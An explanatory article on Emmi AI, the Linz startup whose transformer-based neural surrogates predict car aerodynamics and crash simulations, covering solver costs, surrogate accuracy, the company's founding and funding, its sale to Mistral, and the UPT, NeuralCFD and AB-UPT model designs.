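# Emmi AI, the Austrian physics-simulation startup that Mistral bought in May 2026

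## What Emmi AI did and what its models replace

Emmi AI was a software company in Linz, Austria. It built neural networks that predict the results of engineering simulations, such as the drag on a car body or the stress in a metal part, in seconds instead of hours or days. It spun out of the Austrian research firm NXAI in 2024 and sold its models to industrial companies. Tech.eu's *Austria’s Emmi AI raises €15M to bring real-time AI simulations* lists aerospace, automotive, energy and semiconductors among its markets. In May 2026 the French AI company Mistral agreed to buy Emmi AI and take on its founders and a team of more than 30, according to Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026).

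Emmi and Mistral both call models of this kind Physics AI, and Emmi called its larger ones large engineering models. Emmi wrote on its home page that they "replace solvers", the programs that engineers have relied on for this work for decades.

### How engineers test a design by simulation

To find out how a new car body will behave in the wind, an engineer first draws it in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. Meshing software then divides the space around the body into a mesh of small cells. A solver, which is conventional software that computes a physical process from its equations, calculates how the air's speed and pressure change in each cell over a very short interval, given the state of the neighbouring cells. It then repeats the calculation for each following interval. At the end, the engineer reads off the result they need, often the drag.

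For flowing air, gas or liquid, this kind of simulation goes by the name of computational fluid dynamics (CFD). Its basis is the Navier–Stokes equations, which Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralCFD*, an early Emmi paper, give for car aerodynamics as

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u + μ∇²u − ∇p + f,  with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of the air, p its pressure, μ its viscosity and f any outside force. The left-hand equation describes how the air's motion changes as the flow carries momentum along, internal friction slows it and pressure differences push it. The condition on the right means that no air appears or disappears. To get the drag, the software adds up pressure and friction over the surface of the car. It then converts the resulting force F into a drag coefficient, C = 2F/(ρv²A), where ρ is the air density, v the speed and A the frontal area, so that engineers can compare cars of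 different sizes.

Engineers use finite element analysis (FEA) to simulate how solid parts bend, heat up or break. The software divides each part into a mesh of small connected elements, whose corners are called nodes. In a crash simulation, the solver calculates how each node moves as the metal folds, and the engineer reads off results such as the peak stress or how far the front end has crumpled.

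### Why solvers are slow

In *DrivAerML*, Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) simulated the airflow around 500 variants of a generic saloon car. For each car, generating a mesh of about 160 million cells took less than an hour, but the solver then typically needed around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores. That is about 61,000 core-hours, or seven years on a single core.

These simulations take so much computation because of turbulence. Behind a car, the air breaks up into eddies of very different sizes. The car is metres long, but the smallest grid cells measure millimetres, and the solver has to step through several seconds of flow in tenths of a millisecond before the average settles. Ashton and colleagues continued each run until they knew the drag coefficient to within 0.0015, which is a force of roughly 3 newtons at the simulated 140 km/h. A solver can finish in a few hours if it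 replaces the eddies with a statistical model of their average effect, but the results become unreliable where the flow separates from the body, which is where much of the drag arises. Ashton and colleagues judge that computing every eddy will remain impractical for decades.

Crash simulations also take a lot of computing time. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Chevrolet Silverado pickup hitting a rigid wall. The truck model had 979,490 nodes, 963,659 elements and more than 7,000 spot welds, and one run took 2.33 hours on 128 cores, or about 298 core-hours. That is a small fraction of the airflow figure, but the model is also small by industry standards. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)*, production meshes exceed 20 million nodes, and the most detailed simulations run on hundreds or thousands of cores for up to 24 hours.

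Crash solvers are slow because their time steps are so short. An impact, in which metal yields and parts fold into one another, lasts about a tenth of a second, so simulating it at half a microsecond per step takes 200,000 steps. Longer steps save time but reduce accuracy. When Elrefaie and colleagues doubled the step to one microsecond on a coarse model of a Toyota Yaris, the run time fell from 97 minutes to 48, but the peak energy absorbed by the structure rose from 6% to 27% above the figure from a standard commercial solver.

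Physical tests don't solve the problem, since each crash destroys a prototype. Elrefaie and colleagues note that Toyota's 2010 estimate for one was about $30,000 and 11 working days. Mistral AI's *Introducing Physics AI at Mistral* (2026) is a sales pitch, but the arithmetic above supports its complaint that engineers can test only a handful of variants when they would like to test thousands.

### From solver runs to a neural surrogate

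A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a computationally demanding one. A neural surrogate is a neural network trained on a solver's results to predict what the solver would compute for a new case. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from Emmi, describes one in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

To build the surrogate, the Emmi team used about 1,996 solver simulations of full-size SUVs from the simulation company Luminary Cloud, which had produced the shapes by altering a reference vehicle in ten ways, such as raising the hood, flattening the windshield or lengthening the overhang. The team randomly assigned 80% of the simulations to training. During training, the network received points from each shape and its surroundings and predicted the pressure, friction and air speed there. The training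 program compared these predictions with the solver's values and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Training took 400,000 such adjustments and 13.5 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

Given a new SUV, it predicted the whole surface in about 2 seconds, and the surface and surrounding air together in about 34. Emmi's chief executive, Dennis Just, had told Tech.eu that simulations of days or weeks "now run in seconds", which fits these times. The same article also mentions "milliseconds", but a full-size car at full detail took longer than that.

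The remaining step is to measure the error in the predictions. A network can do very well on the examples it was trained on and badly on others, so the team had set some simulations aside. They used one tenth as a validation set for checks during development. Another tenth, about 200 cars, formed the held-out test set, which they kept out of training and used only to measure error.

The percentage error in such a test depends on what the error is divided by. On the Silverado, the best surrogate that Elrefaie and colleagues tried had an error of 3% relative to the positions of the truck's nodes, but the same predictions had an error of 17% relative to how far the nodes had moved. The 17% is more informative, since most of what makes up a position is where the truck stood before the crash. A surrogate that predicts one quantity accurately may also predict another poorly. In *Automotive Crash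 Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025), Nabian, Chavare and colleagues found that their surrogate tracked displacement closely but predicted acceleration, which matters to the people inside the car, poorly. They suspected this was because the training had penalised only errors in displacement.

A random split also limits what the test error shows, because the test cars come from the same family as the training cars. A low error means that the surrogate can fill gaps between shapes it has been trained on, but it is weak evidence about a different vehicle. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new data. In *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, Razzaq (2026) reports that the crash model Mistral built after the purchase misplaced the structure of a pickup outside its training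 data by 106.2 mm. Fine-tuning on 100 simulations reduced the error to 16.9 mm.

### When a surrogate pays

Every surrogate begins with solver runs, so it saves time only once engineers have used it enough to make up for them. In a hypothetical case, a solver run takes 10 hours, training takes 24 hours and each prediction takes 10 seconds. A team runs the solver on 500 designs, using 400 for training and 100 for validation and testing. At the end, the team runs the solver on the 20 most promising designs to check them.

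| Designs explored | Solver only | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 hours | 5,225 hours |
| 1,000 | 10,000 hours | 5,227 hours |
| 10,000 | 100,000 hours | 5,252 hours |

For 200 designs the surrogate is a waste of money. The two routes cost the same at about 520 designs, which is the 500 initial runs plus the 20 final ones, with training adding very little. Beyond that point further designs are almost free. (The table counts an hour on one GPU as if it cost as much as an hour on a cluster, which favours the solver.)

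Much of the research by Emmi's staff therefore tried to reduce the number of training simulations below 500. For lift on aircraft wings, Alkin and colleagues cut the training set from 448 simulations to 56 and still got accurate predictions, although the errors grew steadily as the data shrank. Bleeker and colleagues first trained a model on 4,000 airflow simulations that took less computation but were less accurate, then fine-tuned it on more accurate ones. It needed only half of the more accurate simulations to match a model trained from scratch on all of them.

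Pre-training also lets someone other than the customer pay for most of the simulations. Razzaq reports that generating the 55,049 simulations in the data for Mistral's crash model took about 12 million core-hours. A carmaker that fine-tunes the finished model on 100 of its own runs pays for the computing for those 100, plus whatever Mistral charges. This is the commercial case for a large engineering model, and it holds only if the model carries over to the customer's vehicles well enough that about 100 runs are enough.

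The table leaves out waiting time. A designer who gets an answer in half a minute can try another shape right away, whatever the totals are. The table also assumes that the surrogate's predictions can separate good designs from bad ones. If the best 200 designs differ by less than the surrogate's error, choosing 20 of them for the final check is partly random, and the team has to go back to the solver more often, which reduces the surrogate's advantage.

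Engineers still need the solver to produce the training data and to confirm the final choice, so "replace solvers" is too strong. A surrogate can replace the many runs in between. Mistral AI describes its crash model in a similar way, with detailed simulations and physical tests for the most promising designs.

### Error against the solver and error against reality

No measurement from a road, a wind tunnel or a crash hall went into the training described above. The surrogates learned from solvers, and solvers are themselves only approximately right. For any prediction,

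prediction − reality = (prediction − solver) + (solver − reality).

A held-out test set of simulations measures the first bracket and is silent on the second.

The solver's own error can be large. Elrefaie and colleagues compared a simulated Toyota Yaris with two physical tests in which the same model hit a wall at about 56 km/h. Their solver, the open-source program OpenRadioss, put the peak force on the wall at 630 kilonewtons. The published figure from the tests was about 550, so the solver's figure was almost 15% too high. The simulated impact was also about a fifth too brief. A surrogate that matched this solver exactly would show zero error on its test set but still overstate the peak force by about 80 kilonewtons. A further 5% error upwards would make its figure about 20% too high, while a 5% error downwards would, by chance, bring it closer to the test result. According to Razzaq,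 Mistral's crash model was also trained on OpenRadioss runs.

Compute-intensive airflow solvers perform better. Ashton and colleagues compared their solver's results with Ford's wind-tunnel measurements and found close agreement for the pressure along the top of the car. The match was poorer for the vertical force and in the wake of the front wheels. They attribute the gaps to differences in set-up, since the simulated car was on an open road and the real one was in a tunnel. That explanation is plausible and hard to rule out. They checked only the baseline car, with and without air deflectors at the front wheels, and none of the 500 altered shapes that a surrogate would be trained on.

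Emmi's papers make clear what accuracy is measured against. Bleeker and colleagues, for example, specify that the near-perfect drag and lift results they report are relative to CFD simulations. A carmaker can use such a figure to judge how far to trust the surrogate to imitate its solver, but it must already know from its own physical tests how far to trust the solver.

The evidence on Emmi itself includes company records, press reports, papers in which its researchers tested their own models, and a few checks by outsiders. One of these checks, *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025), re-ran the evaluation of AB-UPT, Emmi's main published model for aerodynamics. Industrial partners such as SIMCON, a German maker of injection-moulding software, have also made announcements, and Mistral has published material on the crash model that followed the sale.

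## Founding, people and money

Emmi AI grew out of the research of co-founder Johannes Brandstetter, who began as a particle physicist. By his own account, he finished his doctorate after several years at CMS, one of the big experiments at the European laboratory CERN, where he co-wrote papers on the Higgs boson. In 2018 he switched to machine learning and spent two and a half years in Sepp Hochreiter's group in Linz. Hochreiter invented LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that dominated speech and text processing until 2017.

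Brandstetter spent 2021 to 2023 in Amsterdam, first in Max Welling's machine-learning lab and then at Microsoft Research. There he worked on neural surrogates for partial differential equations such as Navier–Stokes, then moved on to large problems such as weather and climate. Emmi AI's website credits him as co-architect of Aurora, "the world's first AI foundation model for weather forecasting". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that users adapt to particular tasks. The word "first" is doubtful, because in October 2023, the year before Aurora came out, Brandstetter presented a paper he had co-written on ClimaX, subtitled "A foundation model for weather and climate".

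That same month Brandstetter returned to Linz to lead a new group at Johannes Kepler University (JKU), called "AI for data-driven simulations". On his web page he complained that every industrial process needs its own specialised software, and that engineers have to rerun the whole simulation whenever a parameter changes. He wanted to make Linz a centre for solving these problems. The page already contained most of Emmi's sales pitch. He wrote that "thousands and thousands of compute hours" go into simulating turbulence, air flows, heat transfer in materials and traffic flows, and Dennis Just gave Tech.eu the same list in the same order when Emmi raised money in 2025.

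### NXAI and its simulation group

In February 2024 Brandstetter took a second post, as head of simulation research at NXAI, a new AI company in Linz. JKU's *AI Made in Europe* dates NXAI's establishment to December 2023. CEE Legal Matters' *BPV Huegel Advises Josef Hochreiter on Establishing NXAI* lists its three owners as Pierer Digital (37%), Netural X (37%) and Hochreiter (26%). JKU expected Pierer Digital, a holding company, to secure the initial funding. Netural X is a company builder, a firm that starts other firms, and Netural counts NXAI as its first spin-off. Emmi was in turn spun off from NXAI about a year after NXAI was established.

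NXAI's main project at the start was a language model. Hochreiter had developed a successor to LSTM called xLSTM and wanted to challenge the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation in xLSTM but roughly quadruples it in a transformer. JKU's announcement covers xLSTM at length and mentions simulation in one sentence, as a further line of research.

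By the end of 2024 simulation had become much more important to NXAI. In an interview published on 12 November by Invest in Austria, the state agency that promotes the country to foreign companies, NXAI's founder and chair, Albert Ortig, said the company was already working with industrial customers on simulation (*NXAI*, 2024). The next xLSTM model was still a few weeks from release. Ortig described the research of Hochreiter's and Brandstetter's teams as the basis of NXAI's future success and hoped to raise about 100 million euros by early 2025.

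Twenty-two days later, the simulation work had its own company. Ortig had not mentioned a split in the interview, and Emmi's account of its origins omits NXAI, so the reason has to be inferred. The most likely reason is money. A venture fund that believes in engineering simulation may not want to fund a language model as well, and a separate company lets it back only the simulation work. The technical goals also differed, since Emmi built its main models on transformers and Hochreiter was trying to replace them, but NXAI had housed both groups for most of a year despite this difference.

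### The company on paper

The most reliable founding date for Emmi AI is 4 December 2024, which its *Imprint*, the legal notice on its website, gives as the date of the declaration that established the company. Schoenherr's *Austria* (2026), a press release from the law firm that advised Emmi's investors, also puts the founding in that month. Emmi AI GmbH is a limited liability company at Bürgerstraße 6 in Linz, registered with the Linz regional court under the number FN 643484 a. Mistral announced the purchase on 19 May 2026, seventeen and a half months after the founding, which is why some accounts put Emmi's time as an independent company at 17 months and others at 18.

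The word "declaration" on Emmi's website suggests, if the English wording is exact, that the company started with one owner and the others joined later. Under Austrian law, a single shareholder sets up a limited company by declaration, while two or more sign articles of association. The imprint does not name any shareholders, so the first owner could have been NXAI, one of the founders or someone's holding company.

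NXAI owned part of Emmi by the following spring. CEE Legal Matters' *Dorda and Oberhammer Advise on Emmi AI's EUR 15 Million Seed Financing* identifies it as a shareholder with its own law firm in the deal. It probably kept a stake until the sale to Mistral, because DORDA, the law firm that advised Emmi and its founders on that sale, lists two firms that acted for NXAI on the sellers' side. Nobody has published the size of the stake. Emmi and NXAI have not disclosed the terms on which Emmi received code, data and customer contacts from NXAI, although it could hardly have started without them.

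Schoenherr calls Emmi a spin-off of both JKU and NXAI, whereas Tech.eu mentions only NXAI. Both descriptions are defensible, since Brandstetter ran a group at each and the research came out of both. In terms of ownership, NXAI is the better answer, because neither law firm lists an adviser for the university on the sale, which suggests that JKU had no shares to sell. JKU kept Brandstetter's research group. LOGML's *Johannes Brandstetter*, a speaker profile from a machine-learning summer school, describes him as leading the group while he was also Emmi's chief scientist.

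Register entries are good evidence of when a company was formed and who may sign for it, and filed accounts can show what it owned and owed. Emmi's accounts may not show revenue, however, because Austrian law lets small companies file a shortened balance sheet without it, and a company of about 30 people would normally qualify. Emmi's website and its lawyers' announcements contain no figures for revenue, profit or loss.

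The only claim that Emmi was profitable comes from Swisspreneur's *Building a Landmark European AI Exit in 18 Months* (2026), a podcast interview with Just that includes a segment titled "Why They Raised €15M After Becoming Profitable". Without accounts, the claim rests on the company's word. Emmi dates its first contracts with large companies to early 2025 and announced the funding that April, so it would have had to become profitable within about five months of its founding. That is possible for a small team with a few contracts, particularly if some of the customers Ortig had spoken of followed it from NXAI. But a profit over so short a period would be weak evidence that Emmi could make one over a full year with 30 salaries to pay.

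### Three founders

Brandstetter brought the research and became chief scientist. Just became chief executive, in charge of strategy and growth. According to Swisspreneur, his earlier companies include Knip, an insurance app, and Smallpdf, an online tool for editing PDF files. Neither was related to engineering, but he brought experience of turning software into a business and of selling one.

The third founder, Miks Mikelsons, was chief operating officer and oversaw the delivery of projects to customers. Much less is public about him. Emmi's website describes his past only as "building high performance organizations", without naming one. LIAA's *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026), from Latvia's investment agency, presents him as the Latvian among the founders and quotes his hope that Emmi's story will encourage others from the Baltic region to start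 companies.

In May 2025 Emmi AI's *Imprint* listed Just as the only managing director, the person who can bind an Austrian limited company by signature. He alone was therefore formally responsible for the company for at least part of the first half-year. By January 2026 Brandstetter and Mikelsons had also become managing directors. They may still have been involved from the start, since a founder can own shares and run a department without holding that office.

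The founders named Emmi AI after Emmy Noether, the German mathematician who proved that every continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time. The name suits Brandstetter, who had earlier worked on building such symmetries into neural networks.

### The seed round

On 25 April 2025, Emmi announced that it had raised 15 million euros in a seed round led by four venture capital funds, 3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH. CEE Legal Matters reports that a syndicate of other venture investors also took part, but doesn't name them. The announcement came 142 days after the declaration of establishment, although the investors may have agreed terms some weeks before the announcement.

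Emmi told Tech.eu that it would spend the money on hiring engineers and researchers, developing its real-time simulation platform and expanding into more industries. Just later told Swisspreneur that the round let the team keep investing in the technology without basing every decision on how long the cash would last. A rough calculation supports this. If each employee cost 100,000 euros a year, a team of 30 would cost 3 million, so 15 million would cover five years of salaries without any revenue. Computing costs would shorten that, but Emmi has not disclosed them.

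The company called this the largest seed round ever for an Austrian startup, and most of the coverage repeated the claim as fact. DORDA, which advised Emmi on the round, called it "by far the largest". Austria's economy ministry was more careful, attributing the claim to the company in APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026), a press release about a visit by two members of the government to Emmi's offices. None of these sources names the second-largest round or defines a seed round, a label that startups and their investors choose for themselves. The record may well be genuine, but the people vouching for it worked for Emmi or had invested in it.

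At the time of the sale, the Reuters reporters Marchandon and Howcroft made a broader claim, that Emmi had raised its 15 million euros "in Austria's largest funding round in 2025". Read literally, that would include rounds by established companies that raise far more than a seed-stage startup does. Emmi and its lawyers claimed only the seed record. The Reuters wording appears to mistakenly combine "largest seed round" with "2025", so it isn't evidence of a broader record.

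The size of the round can still serve as limited evidence. Four funds thought the company worth a substantial investment when it was less than five months old. They presumably looked at its contracts and test results first, but outsiders can't see what they looked at. The investors' public statements are less useful because they had just bought shares. Peter Lasinger of 3VC spoke of "GPT Moments" in industrial simulation, and Guillaume Decugis of Serena spoke of a "massive game changer". The 15 million euros for the simulation business alone was also modest next to the 100 million that Ortig had wanted for the whole of NXAI.

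### The team and where it worked

Just told Swisspreneur that Emmi had grown around research rather than a conventional sales department. The team published technical work, and industrial companies that came across it got in touch. That work included NeuralDEM, a model of flowing grains and powders that Emmi's researchers had introduced in November 2024, the month before the company was founded. A startup that begins with finished research can approach customers sooner, which helps explain how contracts could follow within weeks or months.

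Emmi probably spent most of its seed money on people. It has not published a headcount for its first months, so its rate of growth is unknown, but its website later described a team of 30 researchers and engineers. A later company fact sheet listed more than 30 people of 11 nationalities. The team had grown to about 35 by May 2026, according to Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026), and included people from JKU, Oxford and Harvard. A single large carmaker can have more people than that running crash simulations, so Emmi depended on its models to do work that would otherwise take many people.

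The fact sheet lists eight locations for the team, an average of about four people in each. LIAA names Austria, Germany and Lithuania as the countries where they worked. Emmi did not specify which of the eight locations were offices and which were employees' homes. Colleagues from elsewhere came to the headquarters in Linz to work together in person.

Emmi's seat was in Linz throughout. The company register, the address in its imprint and its own fact sheet all place it there, and the economy minister and the state secretary for digitalisation visited it there two months after the sale. Several news reports nevertheless placed the company in Vienna. Marchandon and Howcroft called it "Vienna-based" in their Reuters report on the day of the sale. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) and The Decoder's *Mistral AI acquires Viennese physical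 AI startup Emmi AI* did the same, but both cite Reuters, so the three reports amount to one source. Some employees may have lived in Vienna.

In January 2026 Emmi appointed Dominik Nuss vice president of engineering (Emmi AI, 2026). He came from Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, where he had led the work of turning machine-learning prototypes into products reliable enough for carmakers. Before that he had held senior engineering posts at Mercedes-Benz and at Luminar, which makes laser sensors for cars. He was to run engineering from Munich, with regular visits to Linz, as Emmi took on more large customers and partnerships with makers of simulation software.

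The announcement reads as if Emmi planned to grow independently for years. Nuss was joining "at a critical point of our journey", Just said, and four months later Emmi agreed to become part of Mistral. It is not publicly known whether talks about a sale had already begun in January.

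## How the models work

Emmi's main models descend from the Universal Physics Transformer (UPT), which its researchers published before the company existed and had rebuilt twice by October 2025. All the versions are transformers, neural networks that represent their input as tokens and let those tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. In Emmi's models, a token is a list of numbers representing one point or patch of a shape or a flow.

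Attention suits aerodynamics because distant parts of a flow affect one another. For example, a change to a car's windshield can alter the pressure on its tailgate. But attention becomes extremely slow on large meshes, and much of the work in the design papers went into avoiding this slowdown without losing accuracy.

### Attention and its cost

Suppose the network has N tokens, each a list of d numbers. It multiplies every token by three matrices whose entries it has learned in training, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. Stacked up, these form three tables with N rows each, Q, K and V. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT*, write attention in its standard form as

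Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Each comparison produces a score, which is high when the two lists of numbers point in a similar direction. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. The softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … in each row into positive weights that add up to one:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)).

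Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of all the values, which the network adds to what the token already contained.

For example, a token on a car's side mirror might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 with tokens on the windshield pillar, the door and the rear bumper. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the mirror token gets two thirds of its new information from the pillar. Training adjusts the matrices until the weights help to predict the solver's results. Emmi's published aerodynamics models repeat this operation in 12 successive blocks, and after each attention step a small network processes every token separately.

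The trouble is the size of the table of scores, which has N rows and N columns. Twice as many tokens means four times as many scores. By the count of Alkin and colleagues, a simulation in the DrivAerML set of saloon cars has about 140 million cells (slightly fewer than Ashton and colleagues report). With one token per cell, every attention step would have to compare

140,000,000² ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

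At two bytes each, the scores would fill about 39 petabytes. Modern software avoids storing the whole table by computing it piece by piece, but it still has to compute every score.

A variant called cross-attention can reduce the computation by taking queries from one set of tokens and keys and values from another. With N tokens in the first set and M in the second, the table has N × M entries, so the amount of computation stays manageable if M is small. Emmi's researchers used cross-attention in every version of the design and kept full attention for small sets of tokens.

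### UPT: a flow in 512 tokens

*Universal Physics Transformers* (Alkin, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) first described UPT in February 2024, ten months before Emmi's founding. The lead author, Benedikt Alkin, worked with Brandstetter at JKU and NXAI. Alkin and colleagues presented the paper that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

UPT was meant to be a single design for simulations that had previously needed different ones. Researchers had mostly built grid-based networks to imitate solvers that compute a flow in fixed cells, and graph networks to imitate solvers that follow moving particles. UPT can imitate both kinds of solver because it treats its input as a cloud of points, each with a position and some physical values.

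For their largest experiment, the team generated 10,000 two-dimensional simulations of flow through a channel with one to four round obstacles. Each simulation covered 100 seconds and had 29,000 to 59,000 mesh points. UPT's encoder first picks 2,048 of these points at random as supernodes. It then pools information from the mesh points within a fixed radius of each supernode into one token. This pooling takes little compute because information flows only towards the supernodes. The mesh is finer around the obstacles, where the flow is most complicated, so random picking places more supernodes there.

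The supernodes then exchange information through full attention, which takes about 4 million comparisons instead of the 3.5 billion needed for the largest meshes. Finally, the encoder uses cross-attention to condense the 2,048 supernode tokens into 512 latent tokens, which have no fixed place in the channel and together describe the state of the whole flow.

Another transformer, called the approximator, takes the 512 tokens for one moment and predicts the 512 tokens for one second later. Repeating this 100 times covers the whole simulation. The solver needs 2,000 to 200,000 steps for the same period because it becomes unstable when its steps are too long.

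To repeat the step without returning to the mesh each time, UPT needs an encoder and a decoder that accurately reverse each other. Ordinary training does not ensure this, so the team added two penalties. One applies when decoding a newly encoded flow does not reproduce the input, and the other when encoding a predicted flow does not reproduce the latent tokens it was decoded from. The resulting network was about as accurate as a version that decoded and re-encoded the flow at every step. It took 0.3 seconds per simulation on a GPU instead of 2.0, but training took noticeably longer.

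The paper reports that UPT on a GPU was 400 times faster than the solver on 16 conventional processors. On the same processors, the solver took 120 seconds and UPT took 3, so the network itself accounts for a factor of 40 and the GPU for the remaining factor of 10.

The decoder predicts the pressure and velocity at a given position by cross-attention, with the position as the query and the latent tokens as keys and values. Because it handles each position separately, a user can ask for ten points or ten million, including points that weren't in the solver's mesh, and each one adds the same small amount of computation.

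Tests supported the design at this scale. UPT became slightly more accurate when the team gave the trained network more supernodes than it had used in training. GINO, a rival that first converts the mesh to a regular grid, performed much worse when the team changed the number of grid points. On a small set of car shapes, UPT with 64 latent tokens matched a GINO model with 262,144 grid points, and one pass through the training data took UPT 4 seconds, compared with 900 for GINO.

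These meshes were small, though. A DrivAerML simulation is three-dimensional and has more than 2,000 times as many cells as the largest channel-flow mesh. Condensing that much data into a few hundred tokens loses detail. When Emmi's researchers later tested UPT on cars, they left out the final reduction to latent tokens because it lowered accuracy.

### NeuralCFD: separating the shape from the flow

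In the channel experiment, UPT starts from a known flow and predicts how it changes. In car aerodynamics, engineers usually want the average flow around a new body, so the model has to predict it from the shape alone, without a starting flow or time steps.

Bleeker and colleagues adapted UPT to this problem in the NeuralCFD paper of February 2025. Their version, the geometry-preserving UPT, encodes the shape in one part of the network and predicts the flow in another. Every block of the encoder attends to the encoded shape. If the shape entered only at the beginning, a small feature such as the edge of a mirror could fade from the tokens as successive blocks rewrote them, although it may affect the flow a long way downstream.

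Because the two parts are separate, the network can also make predictions without a simulation mesh. A solver needs a mesh, and its calculation may fail on a poor one. The network can instead encode the shape from points sampled on the surface of a CAD model and predict the flow at any positions the user supplies, such as a regular grid. Emmi's website promotes NeuralCFD, the work of Bleeker and colleagues, as simulation "directly from CAD without costly re-meshing". For a car like those in DrivAerML, this would save up to an hour of computing, plus the time an engineer spends setting up the meshing software.

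The saving applies only to predictions, because the network is still trained to match solver results, all of which came from a mesh. *AB-UPT* is clearer on this in the abstract of its version for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, than in the earlier text. The abstract says the model eliminates meshing "for inference", meaning when someone uses the trained network.

### AB-UPT: anchor points

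The paper on AB-UPT, the Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer, began as a revision of the NeuralCFD paper by Alkin and colleagues. JKU's publication database still lists both titles in a single entry, dated 13 February 2025.

The revised paper starts from a weakness in UPT. Its authors tried the older design on AhmedML, a set of simulations of simplified car bodies with about 20 million cells each. UPT predicted pressure and velocity fairly well but was badly wrong about the vorticity, which measures how fast and in what direction the air spins at each point. They then changed the network one step at a time, and Alkin and colleagues report the effect of each change:

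| Design after each change | Vorticity error | Time to predict a full mesh |
|---|---|---|
| UPT | 37.1% | 0.2 s |
| Larger decoder | 15.0% | 1.4 s |
| No encoder, full attention among the points | 6.8% | 163 s |
| Anchor attention | 6.8% | 2.6 s |
| Separate encoding of the shape | 6.6% | 2.5 s |
| Separate surface and volume branches | 6.9% | 1.5 s |
| Exchange between the branches | 6.8% | 1.5 s |
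| Separate final blocks for each branch | 6.5% | 1.5 s |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from shifting computation away from the encoder. UPT did most of its computation in the encoder and had only a single attention step in the decoder. Enlarging the decoder more than halved the error. Removing the encoder and letting the output points attend to one another more than halved the error again, but this turned the model into an ordinary transformer and made it over 100 times slower.

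Anchor attention made the model fast again at no cost in accuracy. The program picks a small random sample of the mesh points, the anchor points, and computes full attention among those only. All other points have queries but contribute no keys or values. They read from the anchors by cross-attention and have no effect on the anchors or on each other. With N points in total and M anchors, the number of pairs is

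M² + (N − M)M = NM.

The first term counts the pairs among anchors, and the second counts the pairs between the remaining points and the anchors. For 140 million cells and 16,384 anchors,

140,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹² pairs,

which is about 8,500 times fewer than the 2 × 10¹⁶ of full attention. Doubling the size of the mesh now doubles the cost instead of quadrupling it. Running time falls by less than the number of pairs, since the network also has to process every point individually between attention steps. In the table it falls by a factor of about 60.

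Memory is no longer a problem either, because the other points don't affect one another and the software can process them in batches. The GPU has to hold only the anchors and the current batch, so Alkin and colleagues can process all 140 million cells on one GPU. Several GPUs could also share the batches and finish proportionally sooner.

Training takes even less computation, because the standard procedure uses only the anchors. The program draws a new random set of them at each update. On DrivAerML, training took about 7 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and used 4 GB of memory. Redrawing the anchors also makes better use of scarce data. DrivAerML has only 400 cars for training, few enough for a network to memorise, but the network almost never gets the same combination of points twice.

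The network trains on anchors, but users mostly want its predictions at other points. Alkin and colleagues found that the error at those points was 0.37% higher, in relative terms, than at the anchors. Including other points in training shrank the gap to 0.04%, but each update took about 70% longer.

Other research groups have tried using approximate attention to reduce the computation needed to process all the points at once. Transolver, one of the models Emmi used for comparison in its tests, sorts the points into groups and computes attention among the groups. It still passes every point through every layer during training. Alkin and colleagues extrapolated from published figures for its successor, Transolver++, and estimate that training on a full DrivAerML mesh would take about 256 GPUs. AB-UPT instead computes exact attention on a sample of the points, assuming that the sample contains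 enough information about the flow.

### AB-UPT: branches

"Branched" in the name refers to three streams of tokens, one each for the shape, the car's surface and the surrounding air. NeuralDEM, the group's earlier model for grains and powders, also had several branches.

The shape branch is a light version of UPT's encoder. For a DrivAerML car, it takes about 64,000 points from the surface, pools them into 16,384 supernodes and lets these exchange information in one attention block. The surface and volume branches have 16,384 anchors each. In the first block of these two branches, all the anchors attend to the supernodes to get information about the car's shape. The next four blocks alternate between attention within a branch and attention to the other branch, so the pressure on the bodywork can depend on the air around it and vice versa. In the last seven blocks, each branch works on its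 own output. The model predicts pressure and the three components of friction at every surface point, and pressure, three components of velocity and three of vorticity at every point in the air.

The model separates surface and air partly for physical reasons. Air sticks to a solid surface, so its speed relative to the bodywork is zero there, and the quantities of interest on the surface differ from those in the air. Separation also reduces computation, since a single pool of 2M anchors needs (2M)² = 4M² comparisons, whereas two branches of M anchors each need 2M² in total. On AhmedML, the separation made training about a third faster but made the surface pressure predictions less accurate. Connecting the branches recovered most of the lost accuracy, and giving each branch its own final blocks brought the error below its level before the separation.

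The arrangement also lets an engineer calculate drag without predicting most of the airflow. The model can compute it from surface points, using the volume anchors as context, whereas a solver has to compute the whole flow. This is why the SUV surrogate described earlier was so much faster when it predicted only the surface.

The surface and volume branches of the original AB-UPT share weights, the numbers the network learns in training, in their early blocks. For the surrogate of SUVs and aircraft, Alkin and colleagues gave each branch its own weights throughout. This roughly doubled the number of weights and made the model slightly more accurate. The change didn't slow the model down, because each token still passes through the same number of blocks.

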